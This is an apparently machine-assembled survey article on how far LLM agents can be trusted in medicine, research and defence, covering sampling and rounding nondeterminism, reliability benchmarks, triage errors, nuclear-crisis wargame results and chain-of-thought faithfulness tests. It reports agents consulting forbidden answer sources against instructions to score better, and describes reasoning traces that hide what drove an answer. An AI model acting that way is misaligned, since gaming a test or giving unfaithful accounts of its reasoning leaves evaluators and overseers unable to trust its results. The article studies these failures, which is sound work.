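# How far LLM agents can be trusted in medicine, research and defence: unpredictable reasoning, deception and embedded bias

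## What LLM agents are, where they are used, and what trustworthiness means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. An LLM agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps. It calls tools such as a database search, a computer program or a laboratory robot, and uses the results to choose its next step. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made LLMs widely known, in November 2022. Four years later, hospitals, research groups and armed forces use agents for tasks in which a mistake can kill someone or mislead a field of research. A test score does not settle when people have good reason to rely on what an agent produces.

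### How an agent works

The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a "harness". The harness, which some engineers call the scaffold, is ordinary computer code around the model that writes its instructions, runs its tools and tracks the task's progress.

The model's own part is narrow. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

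p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the "temperature", which the operator sets. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, while a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that, after the words "the next step is to check her", the model gives "blood" a probability of 0.80 and "temperature" 0.15. About three runs in twenty will continue with "temperature", and everything later in those runs will build on that word.

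The model can only produce text, so the scaffold performs actions for it, such as looking up a patient's record. The scaffold places a list of tools in the model's input, with a fixed format for requesting each one. Whenever the model produces text in that format, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. Coscientist, a 2023 chemistry agent described in the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), had only four commands: search the web, run Python code, read documentation and run an experiment. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

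In an invented example, a woman on chemotherapy phones a cancer centre in the evening and tells a voice agent that she feels shivery. The scaffold turns her speech into text and places it after some standing instructions (find out how urgent the call is, follow the centre's protocol, pass emergencies to a nurse) and the list of tools. The model first outputs a question about her temperature, and she answers that it is 38.4°C. It then outputs a tool call requesting the date of her last treatment and her latest blood count. The scaffold queries the records system and adds the reply, which shows that she was treated nine days ago and has very few neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria. The model next calls a search of the centre's protocols, which returns the rule that a fever with low neutrophils is an emergency. It then outputs a sentence telling the patient to expect a call within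 minutes and a tool call to page the nurse on duty. The scaffold sends the page and the run ends.

The loop does not guarantee that second output. In another run the model may go straight from the temperature to advice to rest and ring again in the morning, and sound just as competent. Such errors are more likely in long runs. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and no later step repairs an earlier one, the whole run will be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Real agents repair some of their errors, because a failed tool call returns a message that the model can respond to. But they also get stuck. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on scientific agents, described "dead loops" in which an agent tries one strategy after another with a tool that will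 never work.

Designers of scientific agents often add a checking stage. In the architecture that Ren and colleagues treat as typical, a planner splits the problem into sub-tasks, a memory supplies context, actions produce intermediate results, and a verifier checks those results and returns the task to the planner if they fall short. In most frameworks, however, the planner is itself an LLM and also does the verification, so the check may miss the same kinds of errors that the LLM makes in the work.

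### Uses in medicine, research and defence

Vendors use the word "agent" freely, for systems that do very different things. Some systems give advice, which a person reads and then follows or discards. Others act before anyone has reviewed their output, for example by routing a telephone call or having a robot add a reagent. Both kinds can run on the same underlying loop. It also matters whether an organisation relies on a system every day or is still testing it, because a pilot usually has extra staff watching.

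Medicine has examples at every stage. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported in December that the institute is extending a voice agent from a pilot to all eight of its North Carolina sites. In the pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. The agent acts, at least in part, because how a call is routed affects the caller before a triage nurse has heard her. The figure measures relief for the nurses, but it doesn't show whether urgent calls still reached them quickly.

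Google's medical chatbot AMIE, by contrast, is an adviser that is still being studied. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston studied 98 patients who talked to AMIE before an urgent primary-care appointment between April and November 2025. AMIE took their histories, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor, while clinicians watched the conversations and could step in. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. They recorded one hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) and added a clinical clarification in five cases. This is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

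Doctors' use of AI is well past the pilot stage. Hayoung Jung, writing on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites reports that more than 80 per cent of US physicians use AI systems in their work. One such system is OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and composes an answer. Chinese hospitals are building their own models and agents for clinical workflows, according to *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Research has lagged behind this use. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a short review, found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, and relatively few prospective studies of agents in routine care.

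In research, most agents that act are systems that scientists have built and described in a paper, rather than standard equipment. Examples from Ren and colleagues include StarWhisper, which plans observations and sends commands to telescopes; ORGANA, a "robot chemist" that questions the user about an experiment before it starts; and CellVoyager, which writes and runs its own analyses of gene activity in single cells, revising its plan as results come in. AI scientist systems cover the most of the research process, from hypothesis to finished paper. Developers submitted three manuscripts written by one such system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. Research assistants that advise are much more widely used. Products such as OpenAI's Deep Research search the web for evidence on a question and return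 a written conclusion, which the reader may not check.

The usage figures for defence are large, and nearly all of them come from the people who run or sell the systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of AI by February, including agentic AI. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) covers the department's portal for generative AI, which offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

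The best-known military system is Maven. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes it as software that brings sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface, where users identify targets and weigh responses. Palantir is the main integrator. Maven is in routine use. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that some 5,500 Marines used it in a single month this summer. Officials said that more than 2,000 targets were identified with Maven and bombed in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, and that the system processes about 6 million pages of text each day. It is unclear how much LLMs contributed to the targeting. GAO gives Maven's function as finding objects in imagery and video, which is a job for other kinds of AI, and the officials did not say what share of the work each component did.

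LLM agents are now being added to such platforms. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes a project that the department announced on 25 June 2026, in which agents analyse operational data and recommend courses of action. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the agents are meant to scan intelligence systems continuously and turn findings into options for commanders within seconds. They had yet to be tested at the launch, and people keep the decision on targets. On a smaller scale, the vendor Danti has agents that compare imagery, sensor data and news reports and mark what is uncertain. US special-operations planners used them during an exercise in Europe, according to the company's account in ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* (2026).

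Army Cyber Command has gone further towards agents that act. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that it was building a workforce of agents to run, defend and attack computer networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command considers, for each task, whether an agent may do it alone. Eubank said that, for now, a human remains in the loop for all of them. Elsewhere, the Army uses both types. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports on a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, and on an agent that cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Like the Duke figure, this measures effort saved. An error rate would be more useful for judging whether the division should rely on the result.

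### Trustworthiness, accuracy and trust

A system is trustworthy for a given use if its properties would justify relying on it for that use, whether or not anyone does. The use must be specified because an agent that drafts good discharge letters may be a poor choice for deciding which patients to discharge.

Which properties count? The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave a widely cited answer in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Trustworthy AI, on this list, is

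- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, a hospital that removes identifying details from its records to protect privacy may then be unable to check whether an agent treats groups of patients alike. NIST does not list honesty separately. The closest items are transparency and explainability, but an agent could give a clear explanation that is false.

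Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is only one part of trustworthiness, and it depends heavily on how it is measured. Jung and two colleagues built a test from about 9,110 scientific questions, each with the conclusion that experts had reached in a Cochrane review, a rigorous summary of medical evidence. They broke the agents' answers and the experts' conclusions into single facts. Precision (P) is the degree to which the reference conclusion supports an agent's facts, recall (R) is the share of the experts' key facts that the agent covered, and the combined score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are. With Cochrane pages and review articles blocked, the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research from 2025, scored 0.337 out of 1. Agents did better with the open web, but their logs showed them looking up the Cochrane answer itself, against instructions. Only the lower score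 is therefore much of a guide to how an agent will handle a question that no expert panel has yet answered.

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how well it performs on average. For example, two triage agents might each get 90 calls in 100 right. If the first always fails on the same ten kinds of call, nurses can learn to take those calls themselves. If the second has a one in ten chance of failing on any call, nurses cannot learn which calls to take. The first is far easier to use safely, although both are equally accurate. But reliability is not enough to make an agent trustworthy, since an agent that always rated one group's pain too low would still be consistent.

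People can trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at an institute of Beth Israel Deaconess, told TechTarget that patients' trust in medical AI appears to come from their relationships with their human clinicians. If that is right, a well-liked doctor can lend credibility to a poor tool. Jung also tested OpenEvidence, a product with hundreds of millions of uses in medicine, and found that 50.8 per cent of its conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the matching Cochrane review. A single contradiction in a paragraph may be minor, and a review can lag behind newer trials. Even so, it seems unlikely that the product is used so widely because users have checked its accuracy.

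Institutions also blur this distinction. The Department of Defense's Responsible AI approach is meant to make its systems trustworthy, but according to GAO, the department's 2022 plan also presents it as a way to foster trust, overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. These aims coincide only if the systems are good, because people are right to hesitate over bad ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes a more sensible target, "trust calibration", which is the skill of relying on a system as much as it merits and no more. This is part of a proposed framework that nobody has yet validated, and the paper notes that no validated instrument measures such skills.

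The philosopher Annette Baier argued in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" that trusting someone is more than relying on them. It means depending on their good will and accepting being vulnerable if that good will is missing. Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his daily walk, would have had reason to be annoyed if he overslept, but not to feel betrayed, because they had only relied on his habit. On this account, a hospital can rely on an agent but cannot strictly trust it, unless software can bear good will. It can trust the company that sold the agent and the clinicians who approved it. People plainly do respond to conversational agents as they respond to persons (AMIE's patients gave it high marks for listening), but this does not show that the agents can bear good will. The dispute makes no practical difference if "trustworthy" means fit to rely on. Baier's distinction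 does, however, help to show who should answer for an agent's failures. Even if software cannot betray a patient's trust, the people who chose to deploy it can, so complaints should go to them.

### What makes a use high-stakes

How trustworthy a system needs to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. A use is high-stakes if its errors are severe, cannot be undone, or spread to many places at once. Uses in medicine, research and defence often meet more than one of these conditions.

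A mistake in treating a patient with a fever and no defences against infection is clearly severe. Irreversibility is more distinctive of agents that act, because a person can catch an adviser's mistake before acting on it. Tang and colleagues pointed out that a scientific agent that picks the wrong tool can set off a hazardous reaction, even an explosion. In war, mistakes are both severe and irreversible, and the pace makes the danger worse. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, although teams work in parallel and the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given strike. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that the speed, autonomy and potential unpredictability of military AI create new ways for conflicts between states to escalate. They add that rivals cannot inspect one another's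 AI as they once inspected missiles. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

Copied errors are easier to overlook, because each instance may be small. Suppose 100 hospitals each write their own triage rules, and each set has a 2 per cent chance of mishandling a certain symptom. On average two hospitals get it wrong, and comparison with the other 98 can reveal the mistake. If all 100 install the same agent, with the same 2 per cent chance of the flaw, the average is still two, but either every hospital has the flaw or none does, and if they all have it, there is no unaffected hospital to compare them with. Something similar happened with older, simpler software. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou recalls that hospitals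 had widely deployed an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before researchers found that it performed poorly at its standard alert settings. Errors also spread through the scientific literature, where a false result in a published paper passes into reviews, then into treatment guidelines, and now into the text from which the next models learn.

Three kinds of failure can cause harm when the stakes are this high, and each could occur in the call from the woman with the fever. An agent's reasoning is unpredictable if the same call, repeated or worded slightly differently, leads it to page the nurse one time and advise rest the next. On most definitions researchers have proposed, an agent deceives when it causes or sustains a false belief in a way that serves a goal, for example by reporting that it had checked her blood count when it had not. An agent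 has an embedded bias when something it acquired in training leads it to judge her case less urgent than a medically identical one because of her race.

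## Unpredictability in repeated and reworded questions

An agent can be unpredictable in three ways, each needing a different remedy. Suppose an agent takes a call from a woman with a fever and must either page a nurse or advise rest. It may page the nurse on one run and advise rest on an identical one. Its decision may also change with wording that should not matter, so that it pages the nurse for "I feel shivery" but not for "I've got the chills". Finally, it may state the same confidence whichever it does, in which case staff can't use that confidence to decide which calls to check.

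### Why identical questions get different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate, since the software draws each token at random. The operator can switch this off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). Even then, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, the same prompt can give different text depending on whether the server handles it alone or together with other prompts. Many developers nonetheless assume that greedy decoding makes a model's output repeatable.

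The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. msuiche gives an extreme example in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A token's score is the result of a very large number of additions, so a different order can change its last digits. This matters only when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, because the last digits then determine which one the software picks.

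The order changes because servers handle many users' requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this in September 2025 as the main reason for variation at temperature zero. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that the load on the server, and so the size of the batch, varies unpredictably. They sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, according to msuiche. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator does not prevent this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch but still vary for users, who can't control which batch their request joins.

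*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the same company published code that makes the result independent of the batch, and that serving software has begun to adopt it. This helps an investigator who needs to reproduce what an agent did. It would help patients much less, because they describe the same symptoms in different words. If the model's scores for "page the nurse" and "advise rest" are nearly tied, repeatable software will give the same advice to every caller who says "shivery", but may give the other advice to every caller who says "chills".

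### Measuring reliability

The most thorough attempt to measure all this comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define a dependable system, and drew out four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and cost about as much;
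- robustness, or how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the instructions;
- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, so the results for those models reflect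 some random sampling.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The formula separates the two triage agents described earlier, which are both right 90 per cent of the time. For the one that always fails on the same kinds of call, p is 1 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the tenth, so its score is 1. For the one that can fail on any call, p is 0.9 everywhere, which gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and it gets all five runs of a task right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A benchmark that runs every task once cannot distinguish between the two.

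Because p is estimated from only five runs, chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. The second agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. The team also corrected the formula after readers found a mistake in the preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old version gave zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, so scores quoted from the preprint are too low.

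On the corrected measure, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 across the two benchmarks and 0.60 on GAIA alone. The GAIA score means that, for a randomly chosen task, two of the five runs picked at random will have different outcomes about a quarter of the time, with one succeeding and the other failing. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scores higher, at 0.80 across both benchmarks, but its accuracy is only 17 per cent, and an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. The consistency score therefore means little unless it is read alongside accuracy. This also weakens one of the study's findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. That may be right, but some of the small models' consistency probably comes from failing the same tasks every time.

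Other tests show the same gap between what an agent can do and what it does consistently. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of 107 planning and optimisation problems, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. Of the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 at least once and only one in all three runs.

Studies disagree about where runs diverge. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks and found that agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to them. The tasks probably account for much of this disagreement, since agents working on GAIA use the open web. In the 2026 study, differences in the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but differences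 in the details were not a significant predictor. I would be wary of applying that finding to medicine, where a detail could be a dose.

Most agents still performed well when the testers made tools fail or reordered the fields in a database. Surprisingly, rephrasing the instructions did more damage. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability keeps only 77 per cent of its accuracy when the same questions are reworded, and the worst keeps 66 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a few may have changed the meaning.

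To measure predictability, the testers asked each agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, has improved in recent models. But if an agent is right on 70 per cent of tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its confidence scores still don't help anyone decide which answers to check. For that, the pattern of scores needs good discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which is right 80 per cent of the time, scores 0.54, and the best score of any agent is 0.75. If a hospital used the most accurate agent and sent only its low-confidence calls to a nurse, it would be choosing those calls almost at random.

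Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, and most violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong refunds and charges. However, another LLM judged the violations, and its judgements are not fully reliable either.

### Will better models solve the problem?

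Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right would also be perfectly consistent, so the problem would vanish if models improved enough. But they say no agent is close to always being right on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving on to harder ones.

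Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the study, estimate that an agent would have to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate before its unpredictability stopped mattering in high-stakes work without supervision. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, because reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy but not necessarily slowly. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 per cent in about three years. They doubt that it will, on the reasonable guess that the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be as hard as the step from 90 to 99.

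There is little evidence on the newest models. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) gave agents two attempts at each of 18 tasks in which they had to work out what an electronic circuit does by experimenting on its pins, and then rebuild it. In the harder setting, GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on 28 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 33 per cent, and the scores of the two attempts differed by 15 to 16 percentage points on average. When the agents had guidance about the circuit's function, the gap fell to 11 points for Astra and 7 for Opus. Eighteen tasks is a small sample, but *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also found that clear instructions mattered more than the choice of model, so an organisation may gain more from specifying tasks clearly than from waiting for a newer model.

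### Random and systematic error

The two agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time make different kinds of error, and statisticians have a standard way to separate them:

error = bias² + variance

An agent's error has a systematic part, bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and a random part, variance, which is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Bias in this sense is broader than embedded bias, which concerns unjustified differences between cases. Each run scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. The agent that fails at random has an average score of 0.9 on every task. Its error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias squared (0.1²) and 0.09 is variance (0.9 × 0.1), so nine-tenths of its error is random. The agent that always fails the same tasks has no variance. With this scoring, outcome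 consistency is one minus four times the variance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how models fail as tasks get harder. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, at least 30 times on each question in tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. Hard questions could cause both longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. The longer runs had more random errors but about the same accuracy.

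Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of random errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with size, in a trend that the researchers call noisy. All the models grew more accurate with size, but the random share can still rise if training removes systematic errors faster than random ones. This fits the Princeton results fairly well, since greater capability makes agents dependable on some tasks, and people then give them harder tasks on which they are not dependable.

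Repetition can remove random error. If an agent is right nine times in ten on every task, independently each time, the majority answer of five runs will be right 99 per cent of the time. An agent that always fails the same tasks will gain nothing from voting. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Voting works only where an agent can try again, as when a hospital asks for five assessments of a scan. It cannot be used for an action that cannot be undone, such as giving a patient an injection.

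Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. Longer tasks need far more reliable steps. A 100-step task succeeds only 37 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and raising that to 90 per cent requires each step to succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that steps are independent and that errors are never repaired, but real agents depart from both assumptions. Errors tend to cluster in difficult runs. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its runs and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right in the other half. The average step is still right 95 per cent of the time, but 67 per cent of ten-step runs succeed, compared with 60 per cent if errors were independent. Repairs also raise the success rate. If an agent is right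 on 99 per cent of steps and a checking stage catches and fixes half of its errors, success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 per cent. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast of any particular agent's results, although it shows why an agent that looks nearly perfect on single steps can still fail at most long tasks.

### Reworded medical questions

Researchers can test how sensitive models are to the form of a medical exam question by changing the form without changing the medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers" and kept 68 questions for which this was clearly the right choice. All six models lost accuracy, from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3. These models are now old, and the new format is probably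 harder for people too, since it requires ruling out every other option. But the largest losses suggest that some of the models' high exam scores came from recognising familiar answers.

Changes to a patient's story are closer to what an agent encounters in real use. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were nearly 12 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval about 4 to 37), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A relative's opinion can be informative, but it should not outweigh unchanged symptoms and measurements.

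The product also underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of the true emergencies. It recognised classic ones such as stroke, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. Much of this error looks systematic, and repeating the question would not have helped those patients. The results come from written cases, and a real conversation might have brought out more or fewer symptoms.

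### Advice on nuclear crises

Military use has no answer key of this kind, so consistency is one of the few things testers can measure. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues summarise two early wargame studies from 2024 in the paper on their own, much larger test. In a game among invented nations, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, sometimes into arms races and in rare cases to nuclear use, and that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues ran a US–China game without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and changed their responses when the scenario changed. The models in both games are now several generations old.

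In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to the design of an earlier wargame study. The interventions substantially reduced escalation, and Elbaum and Panter argued that calls to restrict LLMs in national security were premature. Their result shows that a modest change to the set-up can make a model less aggressive. This is only partly reassuring, because another modest change, perhaps an accidental one, might make it more aggressive.

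*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested this sensitivity with 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real states in the decision-maker's role and added framing sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

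All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The table gives both shares for each model.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
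| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Requiring all five runs to agree is a strict standard, since a model that picks an option 85 per cent of the time will pick it in all five runs only 44 per cent of the time. At least four runs agreed on 67 per cent of the escalation prompts. The researchers also set the temperature to 1 and shuffled the options on every run, so some variation was to be expected. Mixing nuclear and non-nuclear advice is harder to excuse, because chance should not decide whether an adviser recommends a nuclear option. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which other runs gave non-nuclear ones.

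Agreement was higher on arms control (65 per cent of prompts) and on stopping other states' programmes (63 per cent). On whether to acquire nuclear weapons it was 99 per cent, because nearly every answer was no. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Most nuclear recommendations were for threats rather than use. The share of answers recommending either ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

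The models' answers depended heavily on which state they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the states' real doctrines, and whether any of it is bias is a separate question. Framing mattered less. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. When the added sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

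These numbers come from models answering single multiple-choice questions in English, without the tools, documents and standing instructions that a military agent would have. The fixed options also left out answers that models sometimes preferred. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Behaviour may also differ over a long crisis. In Payne's multi-round simulation, the norm against nuclear use did not restrain models.

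The benchmark has no human answers to compare with, and Jensen and colleagues explain that even experts can disagree starkly. But when two generals disagree, each can usually defend a settled view, and the commander hears both. A model that gives different answers on different runs is more like one general who changes his advice each time someone asks. The fair comparison would be how often an expert reverses her own advice on seeing the same scenario again. That rate is surely not zero, but nobody has measured it for these scenarios.

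A staff officer who asks a model once gets a single fluent recommendation, with no sign that the next run might have contradicted it. Asking five times and showing how the answers differ would take little effort and would reveal the disagreement. Five matching answers would still be weaker evidence than agreement among five advisers, because the answers come from the same model and would share any systematic error.

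## Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Few professionals have time to run an agent five times and compare the answers, and reading its reasoning is quicker. Most current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor who finds the right symptoms and a sensible argument in the trace will be inclined to accept the conclusion. How much the trace should reassure her depends largely on whether it is faithful, meaning that it states what produced the answer.

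### Faithful, correct and plausible

An agent's answer can be correct and its trace plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, even if the trace is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the agent reached the answer. Suppose a referral letter says that a man with a swollen calf probably has a blood clot. An agent agrees, and its trace cites the swelling and his recent long flight. If the agent would have accepted whatever diagnosis the letter suggested, the trace is unfaithful, even though the diagnosis may be correct and most doctors would find the reasons convincing.

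Correct answers can also rest on bad reasoning, and good reasoning can end in a wrong answer. The same patient could meet with any of four outcomes:

- Right answer, sound reasoning: he has a clot, and the agent diagnoses one because only one leg is swollen, he sat still for eleven hours and an ultrasound scan shows a blocked vein.
- Right answer, unsound reasoning: he has a clot, and the agent diagnoses one because "calf pain after a flight is always a clot".
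- Wrong answer, sound reasoning: he has a clot, but the agent considers one unlikely because a blood test that is nearly always raised in such cases came back normal. The laboratory had mixed up two samples.
- Wrong answer, unsound reasoning: he has a clot, but the agent rules it out because he is 35 and "only old people get clots".

The first two get the same accuracy score, although the second agent will misdiagnose the next passenger who has only torn a muscle. Any of the four traces could also be unfaithful, if it leaves out something that determined the answer.

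Some researchers look for a model's real reasons in its internal calculations. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) finds no clinical study that has done this, and calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. Most tests instead involve changing the input and checking how the answer and the trace respond.

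### Planting a hint

The standard test has four steps, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out in detail:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example a line saying that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count it as influenced by the hint.
4. For the influenced answers only, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

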